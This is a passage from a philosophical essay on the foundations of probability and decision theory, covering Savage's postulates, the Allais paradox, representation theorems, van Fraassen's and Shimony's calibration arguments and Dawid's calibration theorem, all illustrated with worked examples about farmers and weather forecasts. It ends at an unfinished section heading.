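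A less stubborn person can make a similar mistake. Suppose it rains on 35 percent of days, a possibility both farmers in the second example have ruled out. In the long run, 20 percent will fit the record better than 60 percent, and both farmers will become nearly certain of it. They will agree, leave their hay out, and lose an average of 35 every 100 days, when protection would have cost 30. To avoid this, they needed to keep the right hypotheses open, and the postulates don't specify which those are.

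Savage adds that evidence makes opinions similar but not identical. However many observations are planned in advance, some pairs of opinions, neither of them extreme, should not be expected to end up close together. The theorem may never help two farmers who have only a few seasons in which to make their decisions.

### Whether the axioms are requirements of reason

The argument for maximising expected utility can be no better than its postulates. The most famous challenge to them is a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s. One of 100 numbered tickets will be drawn. The first choice is between options A and B, and the second is between options C and D.

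| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| D | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people choose A, because they would hate to lose a certain half million, but also choose D, because a 10 percent chance of the larger prize seems better than an 11 percent chance of the smaller. These preferences violate the sure-thing principle. A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, as do C and D, so those tickets should not affect either choice. On the other eleven tickets, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D, so anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D. No utilities can fit both choices. If $0 has a utility of 0, choosing A requires 0.11 × *u*($500,000) to be greater than 0.10 × *u*($2,500,000), and choosing D requires it to be smaller.

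Savage chose A and D when Allais put these questions to him. He then set out the options by ticket number, concluded that his preference for D had been a mistake, and changed it. He thought people should use the postulates in this way. He says that whenever he finds his preferences going in a circle, he feels uncomfortable, much as he does about contradictory beliefs, and has no difficulty reversing one of the preferences. But he also imagines someone who says that the postulates offend his taste, and admits, "I don't see how I could really controvert him".

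Allais thought the original choices were reasonable. One defence of them is that winning nothing after turning down a certain half million is worse than winning nothing in a lottery that was always likely to pay nothing. If these are different consequences, the choices no longer violate the sure-thing principle. The reply about the bathing suit redescribes the consequences in the same way. However, if any feature of a situation can count as part of the consequence, no choices could violate the principle. Its defenders therefore have to say which differences a reasonable person may care about, and they can't determine that from consistency alone.

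Similar doubts apply to the farmer who has a credence of 0.15 in rain but pays 0.2 for protection because she gives extra weight to the worst case. That choice alone violates no postulate, since someone with a credence of 0.25 would also make it. If she shows the same caution in her other choices, she may eventually violate the sure-thing principle, but she can then give Allais's answer.

The ordering postulate is also very demanding. Savage notes that his postulates imply he can determine his probability that the next president will be a Democrat to any accuracy, which he obviously can't. He considered letting some pairs of acts be incomparable but guessed that this would prove a blind alley, although in the 1972 edition he mentions attempts to replace a person's single probability function with a set of them. Suppose a farmer can say only that her probability of rain is between 0.2 and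 0.4, and protection costs 0.3. She may have no preference between protecting the hay and leaving it, without being exactly indifferent. Her opinions seem to have a gap, but it is hard to see any inconsistency in them. Fine divisibility is no more plausible as a requirement of reason, since a person isn't irrational for having no preferences about long sequences of coin tosses.

### Representation and real credences

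Suppose the farmer satisfies every postulate. We can then describe her as maximising expected utility with a probability of 0.3 for rain, but it doesn't follow that 0.3 is her degree of belief. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that a cash machine can be represented as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic. Hájek parodies the inference by observing that a person's preferences could also be represented as the work of voodoo spirits. That representation might fit every choice the farmer makes, but we wouldn't conclude that spirits caused her choices.

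Lyle Zynda gave the objection a precise form in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000). He argues that the same preferences can be represented with degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, provided the rule for combining them with utilities also changes. He replaces each probability *p* with a number *b* = 9*p* + 1, which runs from 1 to 10. A farmer with a probability of 0.3 for rain and 0.7 for no rain now has 3.7 and 7.3, which add up to 11, more than the 10 she gives to a certainty. To value an act, she multiplies the utility of each outcome by *b*, subtracts the utility, and adds up the results. Leaving the hay out has a utility of −1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, so its value is 3.7 × (−1) + 1, or −2.7. Protecting it has a utility of −0.2 either way, so its value is −1.8. These values are nine times the expected utilities of −0.3 and −0.2,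 so she makes the same choice, as she would in every other decision.

Zynda's numbers may seem to be only the old probabilities on a new scale, like Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. *Realism and representations in decision theory* examines whether such alternatives describe a different psychology or are just notational variants. If they are notational variants, the objection is weaker, but so is the conclusion it attacks, because saying that an agent's credences obey the laws of probability would then partly describe how we have chosen to write them down.

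The theorem's probability function may differ from the farmer's actual credences, because it is unique only on the assumption that she maximises expected utility and values each consequence equally in every state. Meacham and Weisberg note that the standard theorems therefore can't correctly represent someone whose utilities vary with the state. Suppose the farmer has a credence of 0.3 in rain, but any prize is worth twice as much to her on a wet day. Staking a prize on rain is then worth 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 to her, and staking it on no rain is worth 0.7. She could satisfy all the postulates, but the theorem would assign her a probability of 0.6/1.3, or about 0.46, for rain.

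In *Betting on Theories* (1993), Patrick Maher replied to the general objection with an account of what it is to have a credence. He holds that attributing probabilities and utilities to someone is a way of interpreting her preferences, and that the attribution is correct if it makes sufficiently good sense of them and better sense than any rival interpretation. The expected utility interpretation fits perfectly for a person who satisfies the axioms, so there is no further fact about her real credences. His reply answers the voodoo spirits example, since the spirits explain nothing that the simpler account leaves out. It is less effective against Zynda, whose interpretation fits equally well. Maher's defender has to prefer the usual interpretation because it is simpler, and simplicity seems a weak basis for a requirement of rationality.

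Believing something also involves more than preferring certain acts. Meacham and Weisberg, drawing on Christensen, observe that beliefs are connected to fear, anger, perception and memory as well as to choice. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would rather leave the room than brush one off a desk. If we inferred their beliefs only from their preferences, we might conclude that they think cockroaches are dangerous, which they would sincerely deny.

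Meacham and Weisberg also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, after a blow to the head, acquires Moriarty's credences and utilities but keeps his own preferences. He now wants Irene Adler endangered and is confident that a certain act would endanger her, but he still prefers an act that will keep her safe. His preferences still satisfy the axioms, and the theorem still assigns him his old probabilities.

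Suppose a farmer feels 90 percent sure that it will rain, and says so, but always chooses as if she were 10 percent sure. Her preferences satisfy all of Savage's postulates, so his theorem gives her no reason to start acting on the 90 percent. Savage would deny that 90 percent was her probability, because he regards a state of mind that shows only in what people say as irrelevant to his subject. On his definition, however, anyone who satisfies the postulates already acts on her probabilities, so telling her to do so adds nothing to telling her to have consistent preferences.

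## Deriving the probability laws from calibration

Frequencies obey the laws of probability automatically. In any month, the proportions of wet and dry days add up to 1, and there are never more days with snow than days with rain or snow. If credences ought to match frequencies, this might explain why credences ought to obey the same laws. The explanation would concern the weather as well as the farmer's preferences, whereas Savage's postulates deal only with preferences.

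The simplest version of this idea fails. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn thought that someone who gives rain a probability of 1/5 has placed the day in a class of similar days and estimated how often it rains in that class. But people can use different classes for different questions. Van Fraassen (1983), in *Calibration*, imagines that someone in Toronto asks him for the probability of precipitation today. He finds in an almanac that precipitation falls on about one day in five, and answers 1/5. When the same person asks about snow, he looks out at a cold, overcast December sky and answers 1/3. Each answer may match the frequency in its own class, but together they are incoherent, because every day with snow is a day with precipitation. Keynes had already asked why probabilities reached in this way should obey the probability calculus.

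### Vindication

Van Fraassen's answer to Keynes starts from a distinction between two ways of evaluating a decision and doesn't rely on rules for choosing classes. Whether a decision to see a play is reasonable, for example, depends on what the person knows when she makes it, including the reviews and how much money and time she has. Whether events vindicate it depends on how good the performance turns out to be. He connects the two by holding that a decision is unreasonable if it is certain in advance that nothing could vindicate it. He reads the Dutch book argument as having the same form, with vindication meaning that the person doesn't lose money.

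If credences are about frequencies, then calibration vindicates them. Van Fraassen supports this with a short proof. Suppose a forecaster sorts days into classes that don't overlap, knows how often it rains in each, and announces that frequency. If the days he faces are typical of their classes, he must be perfectly calibrated. For example, if it rains on 30 percent of 40 foggy days and 30 percent of 60 clear ones, he announces 0.3 on all 100 days, and it rains on 12 + 18 = 30 of them.

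The converse is false, because a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense and still be incoherent. In van Fraassen's example, someone answers three questions about each of 100 days and gives the same three forecasts every day.

| Question | Forecast | Proportion of days on which the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Will it rain? | 3/10 | 0 |
| Will it rain or snow? | 1/2 | 1/2 |
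| Will it rain, snow or hail? | 3/10 | 6/10 |

The forecaster has made 300 forecasts. He gave a probability of 3/10 to 200 of them. None of the first hundred of these came true and 60 of the second hundred did, so the overall frequency was 60/200, or 3/10. He gave a probability of 1/2 to the other 100, and half of those came true. His calibration is therefore perfect, yet he thinks rain or snow more probable than rain, snow or hail.

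Two errors of 3/10 in opposite directions have cancelled out. To prevent this, van Fraassen sorts forecasts by the kind of event as well as by the stated probability. The forecasts of 3/10 for rain then have a frequency of 0 and those for rain, snow or hail have a frequency of 6/10, so neither group is calibrated. An argument from calibration to coherence therefore needs this stricter definition of calibration, and a good record under the ordinary definition is no evidence that a forecaster is coherent.

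### Potential calibration

The stricter definition works poorly for small sets of forecasts. If the farmer makes a single forecast, the frequency of rain is either 0 or 1, so she can be perfectly calibrated only by being certain. With ten forecasts, her credences would have to be multiples of 0.1. It would be absurd to call a credence of 0.3 unreasonable just because she has an opinion about only one day.

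Van Fraassen's solution is to add imaginary days. If someone has a credence of 0.3 in rain today, we can add nine more days about which she has the same credences and suppose it rains on three of the ten. The added cases must resemble the original. Otherwise, someone with a credence of 1/6 in rain today and 1/6 in no rain could add a thousand rolls of a fair die, give each a 1/6 chance of an ace, and probably be well calibrated over all 1,002 forecasts. So van Fraassen counts two days as alike only if the person has the same credence in every kind of weather on both.

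A person's credences are calibrated to within *q* if, for every kind of event and every number the person assigns to it, that number differs from the frequency by no more than *q*. They are potentially calibrated if, for any *q* above zero, we can add enough similar cases and describe a possible world in which they are calibrated to within *q*. Van Fraassen calls a person's credences frequency coherent if they are potentially calibrated on every finite set of propositions about a single subject, such as today's weather.

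The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another version of the argument, in which the goal is to match the frequency that a series of cases would approach if it continued forever. That version assumes there is a fact about where an endless series of imaginary coin tosses would settle, which many philosophers doubt. Van Fraassen's argument requires only that, for each degree of closeness, some possible finite series matches that closely.

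### The two halves of the proof

The first half of the proof shows that coherent credences are always frequency coherent. Suppose the farmer has a credence of 0.2 that it will rain all day, 0.3 that it will be dry all day, and 0.5 that the weather will be mixed. We imagine ten such days, two wet, three dry and five mixed. All her credences match the frequencies, including her credence of 0.5 that the day will be either entirely wet or entirely dry.

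To generalise this, we divide the possibilities into the *m* smallest separate cases that her opinions distinguish. Among *n* imaginary days, we can give each case a share within 1/*n* of her credence in it. Every event she has an opinion about is a combination of these cases. Because she is coherent, her credence in the event is the sum of her credences in those cases, just as its frequency is the sum of their shares. The credence and the frequency therefore differ by at most *m*/*n*. Since *m* is fixed, we can make this difference as small as we like by adding days. Some credences can't be matched exactly, such as 1/√2 (about 0.7071), which is not a ratio of whole numbers. But 7 days out of 10, 71 out of 100 and 707 out of 1,000 get closer and closer to it.

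Second, incoherent credences are never frequency coherent. An impossible event has a frequency of 0 in every series, and a certain event has a frequency of 1, so any other credence in them differs from the frequency by a fixed amount. Every frequency is between 0 and 1, so a credence outside that range also differs from the frequency.

For the addition law, van Fraassen uses the fact that in any series the frequencies of "A or B" and "A and B" add up to the frequencies of A and B, since a day with both counts twice on each side. Suppose a person's four credences break this equation by an amount *d*. The frequencies satisfy it, so the four gaps between credence and frequency must add up to at least *d*, and at least one of them must be *d*/4 or more, however many days we add. Van Fraassen concludes that she can't be calibrated to within less than *d*. This is too strong, but any limit above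 zero is enough for the proof. The farmer with credences of 0.2 in rain and 0.7 in no rain breaks the equation by 0.1. She comes closest to calibration if it rains on 25 percent of days, when both credences are off by 0.05.

These proofs cover one day at a time. Van Fraassen extends the result to forecasts about several days by adding a separate group of similar days for each one. When he pools the groups, the combined frequency can't be further from the forecast than the frequency in the worst group. If the days are connected, so that rain on Monday makes rain on Tuesday more likely, he treats the pair as a single subject.

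### Shimony's derivation from estimates

Abner Shimony independently gave a similar argument in a lecture in Pittsburgh in January 1982. In *An Adamite Derivation of the Principles of the Calculus of Probability*, Shimony (1988) asks what reason Adam could have had to obey the laws of probability. If Adam was rational before he had much experience of the world, and reasoning with probabilities is essential to rationality, he must have known, at least tacitly, that reasonable degrees of belief obey those laws, without having learned this from a long record of forecasts.

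Shimony's answer is that the goal of degrees of belief is to match estimates of something objective. Weirich's *Calibration* (2009) describes these as estimates of objective probabilities, and Joyce's *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009) as estimates of relative frequencies. The estimates obey the laws of probability, so degrees of belief must obey them too to reach that goal. For example, if the farmer estimates that 20 of the next 100 days will be wet all day and 30 dry all day, she should estimate that 50 will be one or the other. If she can't tell one of those days from the rest, her credences that it will be wet all day, dry all day, and one or the other should then be 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

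This goal is easier to pursue than the one Ramsey set, because the farmer can check her credence against an estimate even if she doesn't know the true frequency.

However, both steps of the derivation are open to doubt. Estimates obey the addition law only if people make them in a certain way. Suppose the farmer has three almanacs for the next ten days and trusts them equally. The first predicts six days of constant rain and four mixed days, the second predicts six dry days and four mixed ones, and the third predicts ten mixed days. If she takes the middle prediction for each estimate, she expects no days of constant rain and no dry days, but six days of one kind or the other. Averages would give her 2, 2 and 4, which do add up. So Shimony's defender has to explain why an estimate should be an average. An average also depends on how much weight she gives each almanac, and those weights look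 very much like probabilities.

Joyce questions the link between credences and estimates. He considers the principle that if someone has the same credence in every proposition in a set, that credence should equal her estimate of the proportion that are true. He thinks this principle expresses something central to the idea of a degree of belief, but is too close to the addition law to help justify that law. Someone might have a credence of 0.45 in rain and 0.45 in no rain, while recognising that exactly one of these propositions is true. Her credences violate the principle because her estimate of the proportion is 0.5, but someone who doubts the addition law will ask why her credences have to equal that estimate.

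Weirich thinks that Shimony's argument can overcome its objections with a few revisions, and that it is a good alternative to the Dutch book argument. His defence examines what it is to pursue an epistemic goal rationally, introduces a measure of the strength of evidence, and distinguishes the goals of credences from their functions. If guiding action is a function of credences but not their epistemic goal, Shimony doesn't have to prove that credences which reach their goal also win bets. The measure of strength of evidence might answer the person who has a credence of 0.45 in rain and 0.45 in no rain. If her evidence supports the two to degrees that add up to 1, she believes at least one of them less strongly than her evidence warrants. But the argument would then depend on the claim that strengths of evidence add up, and she could ask for a reason to believe that too.

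### Possible and actual calibration

Hájek objects that van Fraassen's theorem concerns only possible calibration, whereas someone who values calibration should want actual calibration. The farmer has credences of 0.05 in rain and 0.95 in no rain, although it rains on 40 percent of days. Her credences are frequency coherent, because we can imagine a hundred days of which only five are wet. Her neighbour has credences of 0.39 and 0.60, which add up to 0.99, so no series of days could match them exactly. But the neighbour's credences are within 0.01 of the actual frequencies, while the farmer's are off by 0.35. If the aim is to match frequencies, it would be strange to prefer the farmer's credences.

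Van Fraassen can reply that he proposed frequency coherence as a basic criterion of reasonableness, not the only one, so the farmer, who meets it, may still be unreasonable for other reasons. This is fair, but it doesn't explain why the neighbour should give up credences that are almost exactly right just because they could never be perfect.

Ruling out the best result can be reasonable. The Stanford entry compares an option that pays either £0 or £100, with unknown chances, to one that pays £99 for certain. Anyone who takes the £99 gives up any chance of £100, and that doesn't seem irrational. But van Fraassen's principle requires people to keep the best result possible, however much they risk by doing so.

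A different theorem, which Hájek also discusses, avoids this problem. For any incoherent credences, there are coherent ones that are better calibrated whatever happens. Suppose we measure miscalibration by adding up the squared gaps between each credence and the corresponding frequency. If it never rains, credences of 0.2 in rain and 0.7 in no rain score 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13, and credences of 0.25 and 0.75 score 0.125. The second pair's score is lower by the same 0.005 at every other frequency of rain. Someone who wants to be calibrated therefore has a reason to prefer the second pair, whether or not the best case occurs.

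But Hájek points out a parallel theorem in which the better credences are themselves incoherent. Credences of 0.225 and 0.725 also beat 0.2 and 0.7 whatever happens, by 0.00375, although they add up to only 0.95. So the existence of better credences is not by itself a reason to be coherent. As with the Czech book, the defender has to add that no alternative beats coherent credences at every frequency. The pair 0.225 and 0.725 loses to 0.25 and 0.75 at every frequency, but nothing can beat 0.25 and 0.75 if it rains on a quarter of days. With this addition, the argument is good for people who want to be calibrated, but it improves the neighbour's credences only slightly and leaves the farmer at 0.05.

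### Credences about one's own credences

Michael Caie argues that calibration and coherence can conflict. *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'* (Mahtani, 2014) explains his example, which in simplified form is the sentence "Annie's credence in this sentence is below 0.5". If her credence is below 0.5, the sentence is true. So is every similar sentence, since she must have the same credence in each, and the frequency of truths is 1. If her credence is 0.5 or above, they are all false and the frequency is 0. She can't come close to calibration whatever her credence is, so van Fraassen's principle makes her irrational for having any credence in the sentence, even though she can have one without breaking the laws of probability.

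Mahtani suggests a weaker principle, that it should be possible for credences like Annie's to match the frequencies, even if they couldn't do so while Annie held them. In his reply, Caie agrees that this is the best way to save the argument. But he doesn't see why anyone should care whether credences can be calibrated unless calibration is a goal, and someone with that goal should get as close to it as she can.

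In some cases, he says, the closest credences are incoherent. Annie does best with a credence of 0.5 in the sentence, which is then false, and 1 in its negation, which is then true, so her credences add up to 1.5. Such sentences are rare and don't arise in practical decisions like a farmer's about her hay. But they matter because van Fraassen's argument uses the goal of calibration to justify coherence, and here the same goal favours incoherence.

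### Calibration and truth

Joyce argued in 1998 that calibration is the wrong goal because a calibrated credence can be less accurate than an uncalibrated one, as in his example of the two neighbours. The Stanford entry gives the example of a coin that lands heads on the first of 1,000 tosses and tails on all the others. For the first toss, a credence of 0.001 in heads is perfectly calibrated, but an uncalibrated credence of 0.993 is much closer to the truth.

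A defender can reply that this begs the question, because credences should match frequencies rather than truth values. The reply is reasonable for someone who can't tell one toss from another and so has to treat them all alike, as Ramsey's man treats his toadstools. A credence of 0.993 in heads on every toss would serve her very badly. The reply is much less convincing for someone who has good evidence about the first toss, because by the standard of calibration she does no better than a forecaster who announces the overall frequency every time. Frequencies may still have a place in an account of accuracy, and Williams and Pettigrew use them to test proposed measures of accuracy.

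### The choice of reference class

Van Fraassen lets a person's own credences determine the reference class. If someone has the same credences about the weather on a June day in a desert and a November day in Scotland, his criterion counts the two days as alike, even if she is ignoring obvious differences between them. The Stanford entry adds that he and Shimony both need controversial assumptions about similarity and about the form of the propositions. Van Fraassen's proof, for instance, covers propositions that attribute a property to a subject, and it requires a supply of other possible subjects with the same properties. It is harder to say what the similar cases would be for a proposition about the origin of the universe.

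Van Fraassen thinks that a frequentist doesn't need a recipe for choosing reference classes, because the laws of probability can determine many probabilities from those already assigned. If a forecaster has given 0.2 to rain all day and 0.3 to a dry day, he must give 0.5 to one or the other happening, and doesn't need to find a reference class for it. Beyond such constraints, van Fraassen accepts that people may choose differently, and describes rationality as "only bridled irrationality."

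In the Toronto example, he therefore has to change at least one of his two answers. He could look at the sky again and raise his probability of precipitation from 1/5 to at least 1/3, or he could go back to the almanac and lower his probability of snow to 1/5 or less. Either change would make his credences frequency coherent, but the second ignores the best evidence he has about today.

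## Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

Van Fraassen and Shimony argued from calibration to coherence. A theorem in the opposite direction shows that a coherent forecaster who learns the outcome of each forecast before he makes the next must be certain that he will be calibrated in the long run. J. W. Pratt proved a special case in an unpublished 1962 paper, and Dawid proved the general version in 1982. According to *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (Vovk and Shafer, 2023), Dawid's work grew out of meetings at the Royal College of Physicians, where doctors and statisticians discussed clinical decisions, and Dawid began to wonder when people can learn anything they want to know from a probabilistic prediction.

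The certainty in this theorem is the forecaster's own. For example, Kadane's forecaster looks only at whether the date is odd or even, yet he is certain that he will be perfectly calibrated. Coherence requires this confidence until the weather proves him wrong.

### The theorem

In Pratt's case, which is the simplest, a forecaster names a temperature every evening that he thinks the next day's maximum is as likely as not to exceed. He takes all earlier days into account when he chooses this figure, so his credence that the maximum will exceed it is 0.5 whatever happened on those days. He must therefore regard the daily outcomes as independent, like tosses of a fair coin. Even if 80 percent of past maximums exceeded his figures, his credence for the next day is still 0.5.

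Dawid's version covers any forecasts. Suppose the forecaster has one coherent set of credences about all possible weather records, and each evening he announces his credence in rain tomorrow, given everything he knows. To test him, we select some days and compare his average forecast for those days with the proportion that were wet. The only restriction is that we must decide whether to include each day using only information available the evening before. We may therefore select Tuesdays, days after rain, or days on which he announced a probability between 0.29 and 0.31, but not just the days that turned out dry, because he would then fail however good his forecasts were.

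Dawid proves that, for any such way of selecting days, the forecaster believes with probability one that if the selection never ends, the difference between his average forecast and the proportion of wet days on the selected days will shrink to zero. Selecting the days with forecasts close to 0.3 gives the usual test of calibration, and other selections give further tests. Dawid does not assume that the days are independent or that the climate stays the same.

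### The proof

Number the selected days 1, 2, 3 and so on. For each day, let the error *e* be the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain) minus the forecast. If the forecast is 0.3, the error is 0.7 if it rains and −0.3 if it doesn't. The expected error by the forecaster's own credences is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × (−0.3) = 0. It is zero for any forecast and any previous weather. We need to show that the average error goes to zero.

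Dawid's proof uses a sum in which later errors count for less:

*S*ₙ = *e*₁ + *e*₂/2 + *e*₃/3 + … + *e*ₙ/*n*

We can think of *S*ₙ as the winnings of a gambler who buys rain tickets at the forecaster's prices, with a stake of 1 on the first selected day, 1/2 on the second, 1/3 on the third, and so on. The forecaster thinks each bet is fair, so he always expects the gambler's total after the next bet to equal the total so far. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

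The next step limits how far the total can wander. The expected square of an error is *f*(1 − *f*), where *f* is the forecast, and this is never more than 1/4. When we square *S*ₙ, we also get products of errors from different days, but their expected value is zero, because the later error averages zero whatever the earlier one was. The expected square of *S*ₙ is therefore at most

¼ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²),

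which stays below 0.42 however many days we add. The martingale convergence theorem then guarantees that, with probability one, *S*ₙ settles down to a finite limit.

Finally, Kronecker's lemma implies that if *S*ₙ settles down, the average error goes to zero. For example, if it kept raining more often than forecast, so that the errors averaged 0.1, *S*ₙ would grow roughly like 0.1 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …). That sum eventually exceeds any number, so *S*ₙ would not settle down.

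Every expected value in this proof comes from the forecaster's credences. If it rains on 40 percent of the days for which he announces 0.05, his errors do not average to zero, and we can learn nothing about his record from the proof.

### Forecasts without feedback

The theorem also depends on feedback. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) consider a forecaster who does not learn the outcomes as he goes along. They conclude that when events are exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference to his probabilities, he expects to be well calibrated only if he regards them as independent.

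Suppose a woman knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails, and has no reason to favour either possibility. Before the first of 100 tosses, we ask for her credence in heads on each toss. She should answer 0.5 for every toss. But the coin will land heads on all 100 tosses or on none, so she is certain to be miscalibrated.

If she announced 1 for every toss, she would have a chance of perfect calibration. Her Brier score would be 0 if the coin has two heads and 1 if it has two tails, for an expected score of 0.5. Announcing 0.5 guarantees a score of 0.25, which is better. She would be wrong to give up the credence that fits her evidence for a chance of calibration, so calibration isn't necessary for rational credence. Her credence of 0.5 satisfies van Fraassen's criterion, because we can imagine many such coins, half with two heads and half with two tails, but it would fail a criterion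 that required it to match the actual frequency.

If she sees each toss before forecasting the next, she forecasts 0.5 for the first toss, and then either 1 for all the rest or 0 for all the rest. Her single bad forecast affects her average error less and less as the tosses continue, as Dawid's theorem implies.

Less extreme cases work the same way. If a farmer thinks rain is equally likely to fall on 20 percent or 60 percent of days next season, her credence in rain on any given day is 0.4. She knows the frequency over a long season will probably be close to 0.2 or 0.6. If she writes down all her forecasts in advance, she should expect to be miscalibrated, but if she revises them daily, they will move towards the true rate.

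This affects how we should judge someone who answers a list of unconnected questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury. Because the same person gives all the answers, if she isn't sure how reliable her judgements are, learning that she was wrong about the tower should make her less confident about mercury. According to Dawid, J. M. Harrison concluded in 1977 that someone who doubts her own calibration will never regard two events as independent.

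### Passing one test and failing another

Dawid illustrates the difference between tests with a forecaster who assumes that every day has the same unknown chance of rain, independently of other days. At first he thinks all values of this chance between 0 and 1 are equally probable. After *n* days, *r* of them wet, his forecast for the next day is

(*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

The forecaster starts with a probability of 1/2 for a wet day. After 2 wet days in 10 he announces 3/12, or 0.25, and after 20 in 100 he announces 21/102, or about 0.21.

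Now suppose the weather is a Markov sequence, in which the chance of rain depends on whether it rained the day before. It rains on 60 percent of days after a wet day, but only 10 percent of days after a dry one. In the long run 20 percent of days are wet, since 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2.

| Days selected | Average forecast in the long run | Proportion wet |
|---|---|---|
| All days | 0.2 | 0.2 |
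| Days after rain | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Days after a dry day | 0.2 | 0.1 |

His forecasts settle at 0.2 and it rains on a fifth of those days, so he passes the usual test of calibration. But he fails the same test if we look only at days after rain. We may select those days because he already knows whether it rained today when he forecasts tomorrow. A farmer who pays 0.3 for protection and relies on his forecasts will leave her hay out on days when rain is more likely than not.

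The failure does not contradict the theorem. The forecaster was certain from the start that yesterday's rain makes no difference to today's once the overall rate is known, so he gave this kind of weather a probability of zero. If he had given some probability to every Markov sequence, he would have learned the pattern. In general, Dawid shows that a forecaster will almost certainly be calibrated in fact, not only in his own opinion, if his model includes the true distribution, he rules out none of the model's possibilities, and long records can distinguish between them. Coherence does not guarantee that his model meets these conditions.

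The usual test is particularly weak here because this forecaster could hardly fail it. Whenever the overall frequency of rain converges, his predictions converge to the same number, even if his assumption of independence is completely false.

### Dawid's dilemma

Dawid saw his theorem as a problem for the theory of coherence, because a coherent forecaster must assign probability zero to being miscalibrated in the long run. In practice, he says, forecasters are rarely well calibrated, as far as finite experience can show, and no realistic forecaster would be too sure of being an exception.

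Giving miscalibration a probability of zero conflicts with what the statistician Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, that no possible event should have a probability of zero. The rule is related to Shimony's stricter standard for bets. Dawid accepts a weaker version, which allows zero for events that nobody needs to take seriously, such as a dart hitting one exact point on a board. He doesn't think miscalibration is such an event, and writes that his confidence in the universal applicability of coherence "is shaken".

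The conflict matters most when a forecaster has been poorly calibrated. Suppose he has announced 0.3 on 1,000 days and it rained on only 200 of them. He could try to correct this by announcing 0.2 the next time he is inclined to say 0.3, but Dawid concludes that recalibrating in mid-sequence is incoherent. The forecaster's credence of 0.3 already takes into account everything he knows, including what happened on those 1,000 days. If he changes it to 0.2 without learning anything new, he has two credences in the same event on the same evidence. By contrast, someone who answered a list of questions before seeing any results could coherently revise her remaining answers after seeing some, because those results would be new to her.

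So the forecaster can keep credences that his record seems to discredit, or he can give up coherence. Dawid would give up coherence. He compares the forecaster to a statistical system for medical diagnosis. Doctors use such a system only while it seems to work, and they modify or replace it when its predictions conflict with reality. He thinks people should treat their own credences just as tentatively. But he admits that the incoherent process may not produce better forecasts, or even better calibrated ones.

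In his comment on Dawid, Kadane accepts the theorem and sees nothing unreasonable in the forecaster's certainty that he will be calibrated. It amounts to believing that, in the infinitely far future, he will have learned all he can about the next day's rain except for an irreducible random element. No finite record can prove him wrong, because even after a million bad days, the rest of an infinite sequence could still bring the average error to zero. The forecaster's credences also already determine what he would announce after every possible record, including a terrible one, so Kadane asks why he should change anything when that record occurs.

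Kadane is right about limits, but this does not fully answer Dawid, because coherence also requires a forecaster to be very confident that his average error over a long finite record will be small. By the reasoning in the proof, his expected value for the square of his average error over *n* selected days is at most 1/(4*n*). For 10,000 days this is 0.000025, so his probability that the average error will be 0.1 or more, in either direction, is at most 0.000025/0.01, or 1 in 400. A forecaster who gave an error that large a 5 percent chance would be incoherent, even though that seems a modest amount of self-doubt.

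Kadane also points out that to have the credences the theorem assumes, a person would have to list everything he might ever learn, including meteorological theories nobody has thought of yet, decide how each would affect his forecasts, and never forget anything. Kadane thinks no human could do this. If he is right, a real forecaster has only a rough substitute for these credences, and may conclude from a bad record that the substitute was poor. The forecaster could then change it without contradicting a settled opinion about what to do in this case, because he never had one. This seems the best defence of recalibration, but it also means that the theorem describes an ideal no forecaster has reached, and that coherence is little help in deciding what to change.

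### The recalibration theorem

Unlike the forecaster, the farmer who listens to him can treat his announcement as evidence about the weather, so she can coherently have a credence of 0.2 when she hears him say 0.3. But she can't coherently use his record to draw up one table of corrections for everything he says, in which 0.8 always means 0.7, for example. Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, prove that no such table can turn his credences, if they are coherent, into other coherent credences. Kadane and Lichtenstein gave an early version of the result in 1982.

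Let *f*(*p*) be the corrected value of a credence *p*. If the forecaster considers *n* events equally probable and exactly one of them must happen, he gives each a credence of 1/*n*. The corrected credences must also add up to 1, so *n* × *f*(1/*n*) = 1, and *f*(1/*n*) = 1/*n*. The event that one of a particular *k* of them happens has an original credence of *k*/*n*. Its corrected credence must be the sum of the corrected credences of those *k* events, which is also *k*/*n*, so the correction changes nothing.

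Suppose we did replace every 0.8 with 0.7. Whenever the forecaster gives 0.8 to an event, he gives 0.2 to its not happening, so every 0.2 would have to become 0.3. But he can divide tomorrow's possible temperatures into five ranges, each with a credence of 0.2. After the correction, the five credences would add up to 1.5 instead of 1.

The proof needs a supply of equally probable events for every *n*. This requirement is weak, since a continuous probability distribution for one quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, is enough to meet it. The assumption that the correction depends only on the number is much more restrictive. If the farmer tends to exaggerate the chance of rain, he can change 0.8 to 0.7 for rain and 0.2 to 0.3 for no rain, and leave his temperature forecasts unchanged. Similarly, an overconfident person may give a credence of 0.5 to ranges that contain the true value only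 30 percent of the time. She then also gives 0.5 to the value falling outside the range, which happens 70 percent of the time. We can correct both credences if we know which one is for the inside of the range, but no single replacement for 0.5 is right for both.

The forecaster's numbers may also be incoherent. Kadane and Fischhoff note that studies of calibration rarely check this. If the numbers aren't probabilities, a table of corrections might still make them more useful. But people's answers vary with how a question is asked, so a correction that helps in one setting may do harm in another. Kadane and Fischhoff prefer to give people prompt, unambiguous feedback, in the hope that their judgements will not need correcting. Kadane and Lichtenstein had been more doubtful in 1982, suggesting that efforts to train people to be calibrated may be misplaced.

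### Weather that defeats every forecaster

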